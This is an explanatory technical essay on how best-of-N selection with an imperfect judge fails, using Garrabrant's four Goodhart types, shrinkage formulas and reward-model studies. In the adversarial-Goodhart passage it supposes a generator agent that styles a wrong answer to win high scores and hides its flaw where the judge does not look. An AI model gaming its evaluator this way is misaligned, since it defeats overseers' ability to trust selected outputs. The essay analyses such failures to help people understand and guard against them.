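# Four kinds of Goodhart failure when an imperfect judge selects among candidate answers

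## How selection with an imperfect judge works, and four ways it can fail

Best-of-N sampling is a way to improve an AI system's output without retraining it. The system writes N answers to the same question, a judge scores each one, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. The answers, called candidates, may be solutions to a problem, pieces of code, plans, or actions that a software agent could take next. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, describes the practice as a standard way to make language models and agents more accurate.

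The judge is almost never perfect, so the method is less safe than it looks. Drawing more candidates raises the chance that a good one is among them. It also gives the judge more chances to err, and the procedure keeps the candidate the judge rates highest, even if that rating is a mistake. Past some point, drawing more candidates can stop helping or do harm. Goodhart's law, an observation from economics about measures that people use for control, covers failures of this kind. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), divides them into four types: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

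### One problem, a hundred solutions

Suppose someone wants to know how many positive integers below 1,000 are divisible by neither 2 nor 5. The answer is 400. There are 999 integers to start with, and taking away the 499 even ones and the 199 multiples of 5 leaves 301. But this takes away the 99 multiples of 10 twice, so the solver has to add them back. Forgetting to do so is the natural mistake, and it gives 301. (A current model would hardly fail on anything this easy. The problem stands in for harder ones and has the merit that a reader can check it.)

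The system sends the question 100 separate times to the generator, the language model that produces the candidates. The generator picks its words partly at random, so the solutions differ. Some reach 400, some 301, and a few something else. A second, weaker language model, the judge, reads the problem and one solution at a time, without access to the right answer. It returns a judge score, a number between 0 and 1 for how likely that solution is to be correct. The system then submits only the solution with the highest score. In symbols, the generator draws y₁, …, y_N independently for a question x, and the system returns the yᵢ with the largest r(x, yᵢ), where r is the judge score.

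In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) describe almost exactly this kind of system, which they built at OpenAI. Their generator wrote 100 solutions to each school mathematics problem, and a judge, which they called a "verifier", ranked them. Selection helped about as much as making the model thirty times larger, but accuracy began to fall with more than 400 candidates per problem.

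### Judges and their errors

True quality is how good a candidate is by the standard the user cares about. This is simple to define for the counting problem, where a solution is either right or wrong, but much harder for an essay or a research plan. In both cases, the judge score is only an estimate of true quality.

Iyengar lists several kinds of judge: unit tests, which run a program and check what it returns; majority votes, which keep the most common final answer; language models that grade the work; and reward models. A reward model learns from people's comparisons to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. A person can also be the judge.

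The gold score is a separate check that an experimenter uses to measure how well a judge is doing. In mathematics it is usually a match with an answer key. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, needed a gold score for open-ended instructions, which have no answer key, and human grading on the scale they wanted was too expensive. They used one large reward model as the gold standard, trained smaller reward models on its outputs, and used the smaller ones as judges. A gold score is still a stand-in for true quality. Even with an answer key, Cobbe and colleagues point out, some solutions reach the right number by flawed reasoning.

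Many judges either accept or reject each candidate, and a judge that gives scores can do the same with a threshold. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines the true positive rate as the probability that the judge accepts a correct candidate, and the true negative rate as the probability that it rejects a wrong one. A wrong candidate that the judge accepts is a false positive. Neither rate means much alone, because a judge that accepts everything has a true positive rate of 1 and a true negative rate of 0.

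Suppose 30 of the 100 solutions to the counting problem are correct, and the judge has a true positive rate of 90% and a true negative rate of 80%. It accepts 27 of the 30 correct solutions and 14 of the 70 wrong ones. Picking at random among those 41 gives a correct solution about two times in three, compared with three times in ten without the judge.

Iyengar splits the chance of success into two factors: the probability that at least one of the N candidates is correct, and the probability that the system selects a correct candidate if one exists. The first factor grows predictably with N, but the second may not grow at all. In best-of-N, the system submits the top-scoring candidate, so it succeeds only if the best score among the correct candidates beats the best score among the wrong ones. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) base their whole analysis on this comparison in *Tail Competition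 Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*. Both scores rise as N grows, but the best score among the wrong candidates can rise faster.

### Why people hope a weak judge is enough

Selection with an imperfect judge matters for scalable oversight as well as for accuracy on mathematics problems. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) defines scalable oversight roughly as the problem of supervising AI systems that may be more capable than whoever evaluates them. The evaluator can be a person, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that once a system is in use, a person often decides whether to accept one model's answer. If the generator is stronger than every trustworthy judge, best-of-N looks attractive because a large number of candidates might make up for the judge's weakness.

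Checking an answer is often easier than producing one. Zhou and colleagues give the example of factorisation, where finding the prime factors of a large number can be very hard but confirming them takes one multiplication. Cobbe and colleagues found that selection remained effective with a verifier much smaller than the generator. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) reports that on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, a model of the same size from a different family checked answers as well as a substantially stronger model did.

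None of this is conclusive. A peer from another family is not a weaker judge, and the stronger checkers in that last comparison had an advantage on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions. Cobbe and colleagues suspected that their small verifier relied on fairly coarse rules of thumb instead of following the reasoning. Such rules can work well on the solutions a generator usually writes but still leave gaps that a larger search would find.

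The solutions a weak judge accepts are also less likely to be right on hard problems, where people most need help. Suppose the same judge, which accepts 90% of correct solutions and rejects 80% of wrong ones, is used on a problem that the generator gets right only 5% of the time. If the attempts are independent, 100 of them have a 99.4% chance of including at least one correct solution. But on average the judge accepts 4.5 correct solutions and 19 wrong ones, so fewer than one in five of the accepted solutions is right. Drawing 1,000 candidates multiplies both numbers by ten, so the proportion stays the same. To do better, the system has to use finer differences in the judge's scores, and it is an open question for any given judge whether those differences still track quality near the top.

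### Selection pressure: N and KL divergence

Selection pressure is how hard the system optimises the judge score. The simplest measure of it is N, the number of candidates, which also measures how much computation the system uses. But N is an awkward scale, because going from one candidate to ten changes the outcome a great deal, while going from 1,001 to 1,010 changes almost nothing.

Researchers therefore often use Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far selection has moved the distribution of answers from the generator's own. The generator produces answer y in a single attempt with probability p(y), and the whole procedure, including the judge, outputs y with probability q(y). The KL divergence is the average of ln(q(y)/p(y)) over the procedure's outputs, measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. It is zero if selection leaves the distribution unchanged, and it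 grows as selection favours answers that the generator rarely writes.

A simple case helps to fix the idea. Imagine a rule that only ever returns answers from the top-scoring thousandth of everything the generator might write. Each of those answers becomes 1,000 times as likely as before, so the divergence is ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. Best-of-1,000 comes close to this rule but falls a little short, since in about 37% of runs none of the 1,000 candidates lands in that top thousandth. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart’s law*, a short introduction to the mathematics, makes the same comparison and gives the standard formula:

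KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

For N = 10 this comes to 1.40 nats, for N = 1,000 to 5.91, and for N = 60,000 to 10.00. Multiplying the number of candidates by sixty, from 1,000 to 60,000, adds only about 4 nats, so OpenAI considers best-of-N suitable only for a small amount of optimisation. For more, it uses reinforcement learning, which adjusts the generator itself towards high scores.

Many papers left out a condition on the formula. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is an upper bound on the true divergence. It is close to exact when the generator is unlikely to produce the same answer twice among the N. Their counterexample has just two possible answers, each with probability one half. At any N, the most the procedure can do is always return the better one, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69 nats, while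 the formula grows without limit. In the counting problem, the formula's accuracy therefore depends on what counts as an answer. Full written solutions seldom repeat word for word, so the formula is a fair guide for them at moderate N. Final numbers such as 400 and 301 repeat constantly, and the distribution over them moves much less.

KL divergence also doesn't measure whether the selection pressure improved the answers. A judge that ranked solutions alphabetically would move the distribution just as far as a competent one. A nat of KL doesn't have the same effect under every method. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moved much further in KL than best-of-N, both when improving answers and when spoiling them, and they advise against using KL to compare the two.

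Overoptimisation happens when more selection pressure raises the judge's score but lowers true quality. Gao and colleagues found that gold scores rose and then fell as the pressure increased.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a discussion of monetary policy that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." He repeated the law in the same words in an article on inflation and the European Central Bank (Goodhart, 2006). Machine learning researchers more often quote a later paraphrase, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

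The original wording suits selection better because it describes what happens to a relation between two quantities under pressure. In the counting problem, the regularity is that solutions with high judge scores tend to be correct. Someone observed this on ordinary solutions, probably while testing the judge. The pressure comes from drawing many candidates and keeping the highest-scoring one.

Goodhart gave no single mechanism for the collapse, and Garrabrant argued in a blog post, *Goodhart Taxonomy* (30 December 2017), that there are at least four. David Manheim then helped him turn the post into a paper, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), which adds several subtypes and more formal models. MIRI's announcement of the paper, *New paper*, repeats Garrabrant's short definitions, in which V is the true goal and U is the proxy that somebody optimises in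 its place. In best-of-N sampling, V is true quality and U is the judge score.

### The four types

Regressional Goodhart is caused by noise in the judge's scores. Each score reflects true quality plus some error, so picking the highest score selects for both. Two equally sound solutions to the counting problem may get 0.81 and 0.93 because of incidental differences in phrasing. The highest-scoring solution among 100 is therefore likely to be both good and lucky, and its true quality is, on average, lower than its score.

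In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches scores so high that the usual link between score and quality no longer holds. The judge may be reliable on ordinary solutions but quite unreliable on the strange ones that a very large sample contains. Among 60,000 attempts at the counting problem, one might end in a page of repeated assurances that the result is verified. If the judge's training included nothing like it, that attempt could get the highest score.

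Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes a candidate to raise its score but its quality doesn't improve, because the two were only correlated. Suppose that correct solutions to the counting problem often end with a check of the result, since a solver who understands the problem can check it, and that the judge gives credit for such endings. A developer who notices this tells the generator to finish every solution with a paragraph headed "Check". Scores go up, but the solutions that had 301 as their answer still have it. The failure comes from altering the candidates, so by Garrabrant's account it doesn't occur when the system only chooses among unaltered ones.

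Adversarial Goodhart requires an agent with other goals that arranges for high scores to coincide with what it wants. For example, the count might set the size of a table in some software, and the generator might be an agent that wants the software to fail. If it can predict how the judge reads, it can write up the answer 301 in the style that earns the best scores and put the missing step where the judge doesn't look. *Goodhart Taxonomy* names this as the main mechanism behind Goodhart's original law, which makes sense for economic policy, where people respond to the measures that governments use. This doesn't settle whether a language model that writes solutions is ever an agent in this sense.

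Manheim and Garrabrant expected the four failures to "often occur together" but thought it useful to define them separately. An adversary can work through any of the other three, by adding to the noise, steering selection into the region of extreme scores, or tampering with whatever connects score to quality. Extreme scores are convenient for an adversary because it needs to control only the few top candidates. A fall in true quality at large N is therefore weak evidence of what caused it. The same decline can appear in a system whose judge scored unfamiliar text and in one whose generator exploited a known blind spot, and the two systems would need different repairs.

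In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) suggested that as optimisation gets stronger, regressional effects tend to appear first, then causal, then extremal, and finally adversarial. They offered this as a rough pattern, without measurements. If it is right, a team that tests its judge at N = 10 and finds only a mild shortfall has learned little about what will happen at N = 60,000. Part of their reasoning was that adversaries that come from the search itself appear only once the search is powerful enough to find them. But a generator that already has its own goals can cause adversarial failure even at small N, because every candidate it writes, including the first, can serve those goals.

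## Noise in the judge's scores (regressional Goodhart)

Even a judge with no systematic bias will, on average, overrate the candidate it ranks first, because the top score tends to reflect noise in that candidate's favor as well as its quality. In the simplest case, a short calculation gives the size of this effect.

### How much of a high score is luck

Let Q be a candidate's true quality, W the error in its score, and S = Q + W the score itself. Assume that Q and W are independent and normally distributed, and measure both from their means, so that a score of zero is an average score. The quality to expect behind a score s then lies on a straight line through zero with slope Cov(Q, S)/Var(S). Because Q and W are independent, the covariance is just Var(Q), and the variance of the score is Var(Q) + Var(W). This gives the shrinkage formula:

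expected quality at score s = s × Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(W))

The formula also holds for the winner, because best-of-N selects using only the scores. Once we know the winner's score, the losers' scores add no information about the winner's quality.

If quality and noise both have a variance of 1, the shrinkage factor is one half and the scores have a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41. The highest of N draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54 for N = 10, 2.51 for N = 100 and 3.24 for N = 1,000. Multiplying by 1.41 gives the best-of-N winner's average score, and halving that gives its average quality. The table shows the results in standard deviations of true quality above the generator's average.

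| Candidates (N) | Winner's quality, perfect judge | Winner's quality, noisy judge | Winner's score, noisy judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 2.18 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 3.55 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 4.58 |

The winner's quality rises with N throughout the table, but only half as fast as its score. Taking the score at face value would overestimate the winner's quality by about 1.1 standard deviations at N = 10 and 2.3 at N = 1,000.

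The noisy judge achieves 71% of the perfect judge's gain at every N, because the correlation between score and quality is 0.71. Making up the difference takes many more candidates, since the expected maximum grows only about as fast as the square root of ln N. The noisy judge needs about 40 candidates to match what a perfect judge gets from 10, and about 3,000 to match what it gets from 100. A noisier judge achieves much less. If the noise has three times the variance of quality, the winner among 100 candidates has an average score of 5.0 but an average quality of 1.25.

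### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts face the same problem when they rank options by estimates such as net present value. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that someone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect disappointment even if every estimate is unbiased. The Effective Altruism Forum's page *Optimizer's curse* quotes their simplest example. Three options each have a true value of zero, and each estimate has a normal error with a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the decision maker expects 0.85 on average but gets zero.

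When the options differ in true value, the best one is chosen more often and the expected disappointment shrinks. It shrinks more slowly than the 2006 paper reported, because the simulation behind one of its figures contained an error. *Correction to: “The Optimizer's Curse”*, published in February 2007, revises the expected disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 for three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart. The decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time in that case, so a selection process that is usually right can still overestimate the value of what it selects.

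The remedy is to shrink the estimates before relying on them. Smith and Winkler do this with a hierarchical Bayesian model, which treats the true values as draws from a common distribution and pulls each estimate towards that distribution's mean. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician's blog post, credits them with the term. In the normal case, the correction is the shrinkage formula above. Its accuracy depends on the estimates of the two variances, so a team that underestimates its judge's noise will shrink the scores too little and still be disappointed, though less than it would be without the correction.

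If the noise has the same variance for every candidate, shrinking multiplies all the scores by the same factor. Their order doesn't change, so the top-scored candidate still has the highest expected quality and is still the one to submit. This can fail if the noise has heavy tails or is larger for some candidates than for others. *Goodhart Taxonomy* accordingly ranks regressional Goodhart as by far the most benign of the four types. It is also the hardest to avoid, since it appears whenever the proxy and the goal aren't identical.

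Garrabrant suggests using a second proxy, with errors independent of the first, to get an unbiased estimate of the winner's quality. In the example with equal variances, a second judge of the same kind would on average score the winner among 100 candidates at 1.77, its real quality, because the second judge's errors didn't affect which candidate won. This is why machine learning researchers set aside test data that they don't use to choose a model.

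The second judge could also help choose the answer. Averaging the scores of two judges with independent errors halves the noise variance and raises the winner's expected quality from 1.77 to 2.05. A single judge would need more than 300 candidates to do as well. All of this depends on the errors being independent, which is doubtful for language models.

### Judges that only accept or reject

The same reasoning takes a simpler form for pass/fail judges. Let p be the generator's accuracy on a problem, t the judge's true positive rate, and f its false positive rate, which is one minus the true negative rate. Out of N candidates, the judge accepts on average Npt correct ones and N(1 − p)f wrong ones. N cancels in the ratio:

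share of accepted candidates that are correct = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

This share is the judge's precision. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives the same expression from Bayes' rule. The expression is easier to use in terms of odds, because acceptance by the judge multiplies the odds that a candidate is correct by t/f. For the judge from the counting problem, with t = 0.9 and f = 0.2, that factor is 4.5. On a hard problem that the generator gets right 5% of the time, this raises the odds from 1:19 to only about 1:4. For 90% of accepted candidates to be correct, the factor would have to be 171. If the judge still accepted 90% of correct candidates, it would need to reject 99.5% of the wrong ones.

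More candidates do make it likelier that the judge accepts something. Iyengar gives an exact formula for a system that submits a random accepted candidate, and counts as a failure if there is none. Write a = pt for the chance that a candidate is both correct and accepted, and s for the chance that the judge accepts a candidate at all. The probability of success is then

(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The term a/s is the precision again, and it is the upper limit on the success rate. On the hard problem just described, the system succeeds 4.5% of the time with one candidate, 17.8% with 10 and 19.1% with 100, and candidates beyond that add almost nothing.

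A judge that gives scores also allows a stricter threshold for acceptance. Dorner and colleagues analyse this with the ROC curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. A stricter threshold requires more draws before a candidate passes, on average 1/s if a share s of candidates passes. Accuracy at very strict thresholds depends on the slope of the curve near the origin, where the judge accepts almost nothing. Under mild conditions, the accuracy of best-of-N approaches the same limit as N grows. At small N, accuracy depends mainly on the opposite end of the curve, where the judge accepts almost everything. Dorner and colleagues prove that results at small N therefore can't in general predict results at large N. In their experiments with Qwen3 and Llama models as judges of school mathematics, on one problem different judges did about equally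 well at first and then diverged.

### Resampling with imperfect tests

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) brought the ceiling to wide attention when many researchers hoped that weak models could match strong ones through repeated attempts. The study used two sets of programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP, in which each problem comes with a few unit tests. Those tests served as the judge, and much larger test suites for the same problems provided the gold score. For most models, the data included at least 200 attempts per HumanEval problem.

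Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. For several models, the accepted programs were correct less often than single attempts by GPT-4o, then a leading model, and no number of samples could close that gap. Stroebl and colleagues concluded that resampling can raise accuracy only up to a limit whenever the judge produces false positives.

They also found that the proportion of wrong programs among the accepted ones grew with the number of attempts. This is consistent with the precision formula, which applies to one problem at a time, because a benchmark mixes easy problems with hard ones. In their model of the process, which uses values measured for Llama 3.1 8B, Llama solves 58% of problems with probability 0.87 per attempt and the rest with probability 0.13. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. Among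 programs accepted on the first attempt, 84% are correct. A problem whose first program was rejected is probably a hard one, so only 58% of the programs accepted on the second attempt are correct, and 42% on the third.

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports the same pattern in mathematical reasoning. When human experts rechecked accepted solutions, they found more false positives on problems where the generator had needed many attempts to produce one that was accepted.

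True quality, measured as the number of correctly solved problems, still never falls in this model, though it levels off. Extra attempts only go to problems that have no accepted answer yet, and some of those attempts succeed. Some curves in Stroebl and colleagues' paper bend downwards because they include a penalty for each wrong answer, which is a sensible way to account for bugs in deployed software. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the value of a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models compared.

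Later measurements support the ceiling but complicate the explanation for it. Iyengar found that the HumanEval tests accept 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, an early and weak model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. The false positive rate therefore depends on both the judge and the generator. This is compatible with the result of Stroebl and colleagues, who measured wrong programs as a share of accepted ones. A generator that is right 90% of the time writes few wrong programs, so even if 31% of them pass, 97% of the accepted programs are correct. For a generator that is right 10% of the time, with 1.5% of its wrong programs passing, the figure is 88%.

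Asking the judge again reduces noise only if its errors change from one call to the next. Iyengar tested this with eight language models as judges, taking the majority verdict from nine calls, each to a model chosen at random. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, nine calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter compared with a single call, and accuracy rose by 4.8 percentage points at N = 64. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, acceptance of wrong answers rose slightly, from 50.7% to 53.4%, and accuracy barely changed. At least six of the eight judges accepted a third of the wrong MATH-500 answers. Errors shared by so many judges depend on the answer, so averaging over those judges will not remove them.

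### Preference data as the limit on a reward model

Part of the noise in a reward model's scores comes from training on a limited number of comparisons. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) find that the gain in true quality that M comparisons can support grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where K is the most that selection may move the generator's distribution, measured in nats of KL divergence.

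Their theoretical model has a large pool of possible responses whose qualities are independent and normal with standard deviation σ. Any given prompt makes a fraction p of the pool relevant (a different p from the accuracy above). They prove that no method of selection can gain more than

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The proof bounds the gain in two ways. First, a procedure that stays within K nats of one that ignores quality can improve on it by at most σ√(2K), however good its information. Second, M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The data don't distinguish the other responses from average, so the system is choosing the best of about 2pM normal draws, whose expected maximum is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset and a judge that come within a constant factor of the bound, and they show that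 the law keeps the same form when comparisons are noisy.

The ceiling rises slowly with more data because it depends on the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If one response in a hundred is relevant, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling from about 3.6 standard deviations to 4.2. The paper's practical advice is to let K grow in step with log(pM), since a smaller K misses some of the available improvement and a larger one risks overoptimisation. For best-of-N, where K is close to ln N − 1, the number of candidates should grow roughly with the number of relevant comparisons.

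To test the law, Aouad and colleagues followed the design of Gao and colleagues, using a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and judges with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The training sets ranged from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They ran best-of-N on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 candidates each, and recorded the highest gold score each judge reached at any N. For the smallest judge, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The fit remained good for the larger judges, and also when random noise flipped a third of the preference labels.

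This is good evidence that returns to preference data diminish very quickly, but weaker evidence for the exact form. Plain log M fitted the smallest judge almost as well, at 99.0%, and slightly better with noisy labels, though √log M did significantly better for the two larger judges on clean labels. The experiment also tests only the height of the peak, not what happens beyond it, where Gao and colleagues had seen gold scores decline. The theory assumes that a comparison reveals nothing about responses outside it, except through the crude parameter p. Real reward models generalise from one text to another, and they had to here because the test prompts were new. The law's fit is still encouraging, but it doesn't establish that the theory's explanation is right.

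### Is this Goodhart's law at all?

A blog post, *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, objects that regressional Goodhart is too broad to belong in the taxonomy. If it only means that people can't perfectly optimise what they can't perfectly measure, it is obvious and covers nearly every decision anyone makes. It also doesn't match the usual statements of Goodhart's law. Suppose taller people are on average better at basketball, even among the very tall. Choosing players by height won't find the best player, but height was an imperfect measure before anyone selected on it and is no worse afterwards, so no regularity has collapsed. The post would reserve the term "Goodhart" for failures that go beyond this irreducible error.

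*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a "very weak version of Goodhart's law" when the error is normally distributed, and *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) uses "benign" for the case where both quality and error have light tails. But *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that when errors are sufficiently heavy-tailed, the expected quality of answers with extreme scores falls back to the average.

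The post acknowledges a less obvious aspect, known as "the tails come apart". Even when two measures correlate strongly, the top scorer on one is usually not the top scorer on the other. Manheim commented on the post that his paper with Garrabrant draws this connection more clearly than the original taxonomy did. When quality and noise have equal variances, the correlation between score and quality is 0.71 over all candidates but only about 0.30 among the top 1% by score, so a judge that looks good on ordinary candidates is much less able to rank the finalists.

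The objection is right about choosing, because in the normal model each extra point of score goes with half a point of quality no matter how strong the selection is. It is wrong about forecasting, because people who read the winning score as a forecast assume that the judge's scores are right on average, which is true of all the candidates together but false of the winners. The category is also worth keeping because noise is always present, and without an estimate of the shortfall it causes, nobody can tell how much of an observed shortfall needs another explanation.

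### What noise looks like in measurements

If this simple kind of noise is the only problem, the gold score flattens as N grows but doesn't fall. With graded quality, it keeps rising roughly as the square root of the KL divergence, and the gain in gold score stays a fixed fraction of the gain in judge score. A team can therefore estimate that fraction, the shrinkage factor, at small N and check whether it still predicts the gold score at large N. With a pass/fail judge, accuracy on each problem rises to the judge's precision and stays there. Iyengar shows this kind of plateau for majority voting on mathematics problems, where accuracy stays near 43% while the share of problems with at least one correct candidate reaches 98%.

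Independent normal noise of equal size on every candidate can't by itself make the gold score fall as the number of candidates grows. The verifier that Cobbe and colleagues built lost accuracy beyond 400 candidates per problem, so something else must have contributed.

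## Which errors reach the top of the ranking: the tails of the score distribution

The gold score does not fall as N grows if the judge's errors are normally distributed with the same spread on correct and wrong answers. It can fall if the judge's scores vary more on wrong answers than on correct ones, or if its errors are almost always small but occasionally enormous. In both cases, a few candidates at the very top of the ranking cause the drop.

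### Why only the top scores matter at large N

If everything the generator might write were ranked by judge score, the winner among 100 candidates would come from the top 1% of that ranking 63% of the time. With 1,000 candidates, it would do so more than 99.99% of the time, so the judge's ordering of the other 99% would have almost no effect on the result.

*Whether or Where?* (2026) describes this in general terms using Q(u), the average quality of candidates at rank u, where u runs from 0 at the bottom of the ranking to 1 at the top. The expected quality of the winner depends on the judge only through Q. When the number of candidates goes from N to N + 1, the change in expected quality is the slope of Q added up over all ranks, with weight u^N × (1 − u). This weight peaks at u = N/(N + 1), so at N = 1,000 the value of another candidate depends mostly on whether quality is still rising in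 the top few thousandths of the ranking. More candidates always help if Q rises all the way to the top, but if Q turns down near the top, the expected quality of the best-of-N winner also falls once N is large enough.

Only the ranks matter, so any rescaling that keeps the scores in the same order, such as squeezing them all into the range from 0 to 1, leaves every choice unchanged.

### The best wrong answer against the best correct one

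When each answer is either right or wrong and the generator is right with probability p, a sample of N candidates contains about Np correct answers and N(1 − p) wrong ones. Yano and colleagues use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, to work out which group contains the top-scoring candidate, the one the judge selects.

For normally distributed scores with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the highest of m draws is roughly μ + σ√(2 ln m). Only the second term grows with m, so which distribution produces the top score depends mainly on the means when N is small and on the spreads when N is large.

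The first step, from one candidate to two, is easy to work out exactly. Let q be the probability that a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one. A second candidate changes the chance of success by p(1 − p)(2q − 1), which is positive if q is above one half. Combining this with the contest at large N gives four possible curves:

| | Correct answers dominate the highest scores | Wrong answers dominate the highest scores |
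|---|---|---|
| Correct usually outscores wrong (q > ½) | Accuracy rises towards 100% | Accuracy rises, then falls towards zero |
| Wrong usually outscores correct (q < ½) | Accuracy falls, then rises towards 100% | Accuracy falls towards zero |

With a perfect judge, the failure rate shrinks exponentially in N, the number of candidate answers. Even in the best case, an imperfect judge with normally distributed scores reduces it only roughly as a power of N.

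The rise followed by a fall, which Yano and colleagues call reward hacking, has a simple condition when both groups have normal scores. Correct answers must score higher on average, and wrong answers must vary more. Setting the two expected maxima equal gives the approximate turning point:

N* = exp( (difference of means)² / (2 × (difference of standard deviations)²) )

N* is extremely sensitive to the difference between the two standard deviations. When correct answers score 1 point higher on average, N* is about 7 if the standard deviations differ by 0.5 and about 2,980 if they differ by 0.25. If they differ by 0.1, N* exceeds 10²¹, so nobody would observe the fall.

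Yano and colleagues describe N* as the scale at which the best wrong answer catches up, not as the exact optimum. On synthetic normal scores, they found it agreed well with the observed peak, but the agreement can be poor when N* is large. Suppose half the candidates are correct and their scores have a standard deviation of 1. With a spread difference of 0.5, accuracy peaks at about 5 candidates, close to the formula's 7. With a difference of 0.25, accuracy peaks at about 74% with a few dozen candidates and has dropped to about 63% by the formula's 2,980.

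The drop starts early because higher scores begin to make an answer less likely to be correct well before wrong answers outnumber correct ones at the top of the ranking. In this last example, with scores measured from the wrong answers' mean, a candidate has a 75% chance of being correct at a score of 2.8, 56% at 5, and 32% at 6. A team that treats N* as a safe limit could therefore draw far too many candidates.

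### Means and variances in real reward models

Yano and colleagues studied how real judges behave on 2,878 problem-generator pairs, with 10,000 answers for each pair. The problems came from three mathematics collections and one set of programming contests. Six reward models scored the answers, and the researchers estimated accuracy at each N by drawing 1,000 random samples of that size.

Correct answers had the higher mean score in 88.9% of cases. In 70.8% of cases, correct answers had the higher mean and wrong answers had the larger variance, which is the normal model's condition for a rise followed by a fall.

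Accuracy over all problems nevertheless kept rising up to N = 8,192. With the smallest reward model (1.7 billion parameters), it rose from 32.6% at N = 32 to 37.3%. But on the problems that Yano and colleagues classed as reward hacking, accuracy with the same judge fell from 15.8% to 3.7%. They chose these problems because selection failed on them, so the size of the fall isn't typical, but it shows that average accuracy can rise while selection lowers accuracy on some problems.

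Two features of the data help explain why the condition is so common even though the average curve still rises. One is that N* varies enormously. Putting the published means and variances into the formula gives an N* of about 4 for the reward model RAMO on competition mathematics, with answers by Llama 3 8B. For the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, it gives about 280 on school mathematics with answers by the same generator. When that judge scores competition answers by Pythia 12B, a much weaker generator, N* is larger than any conceivable sampling budget. These are aggregate figures, and individual problems will differ.

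Variance counts low scores as well as high ones. A wrong answer with an unusually low score adds to the variance of the wrong answers but is never selected. Yano and colleagues report score statistics for 18 combinations of judge, generator and problem set. Wrong answers had the larger variance in 16 of them, but in 12 their lower tail was longer than their upper tail. The normal condition therefore probably overstates how often selection goes wrong. Examining the highest-scoring answers directly would be a better test than comparing variances.

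### Rare but very large errors

Errors unrelated to quality can also do harm. Suppose a judge measures quality perfectly, except that a glitch adds 10 points to the score of one candidate in 1,000 at random. Quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, so a candidate with a glitch always outranks one without. The winner's expected quality is 1.52 standard deviations above average with 10 candidates and 2.27 with 100. It falls to 1.37 with 1,000 candidates and 0.89 with 3,000, because samples that large usually contain a glitch, and the system then submits an answer that gained the 10 points by chance.

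With 10,000 candidates the figure recovers to about 1.5, because around ten candidates now have glitches and the judge still ranks those by quality. It can do this because every glitch is the same size. If some glitches are far larger than others, the candidate with the largest one wins regardless of quality.

The distribution of errors is heavy-tailed if the probability of an error exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. When the sum of two heavy-tailed quantities is huge, usually one of them is huge and the other is ordinary, whereas a large sum of two normally distributed quantities tends to come from both.

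*Catastrophic Goodhart* analyzes a score that is the sum of quality and an independent error. If the error is heavy-tailed in a slightly stronger sense than the standard one, and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average quality of candidates scoring above a threshold falls back to the generator's average as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, average quality grows without bound as the threshold rises.

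*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* studies the same sum but examines the correlation between score and quality among the top-scoring candidates. It distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which further selection is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. When quality is bounded and the error is exponential, the correlation eventually reaches exactly zero and quality then stays level. With a power-law error, whose tail shrinks more slowly than an exponential tail, the correlation becomes negative and quality falls.

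When quality is bounded and the error follows a power law, the paper's rule of thumb is that the fraction of candidates selected should be no smaller than the ratio of the error's standard deviation to that of quality. By this rule, best-of-N selection with a judge whose scores correlate with quality at 0.99 could start to do harm after about seven candidates. Drawing 100 safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

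These figures depend heavily on the assumption that quality is bounded. In another of the paper's examples, quality also follows a power law, though with a thinner tail than the error. The error's standard deviation is 1/256 that of quality, so the limit under the rule would be around 256 candidates. But the harm starts only when selection keeps about one candidate in four million.

### Which assumptions decide the outcome

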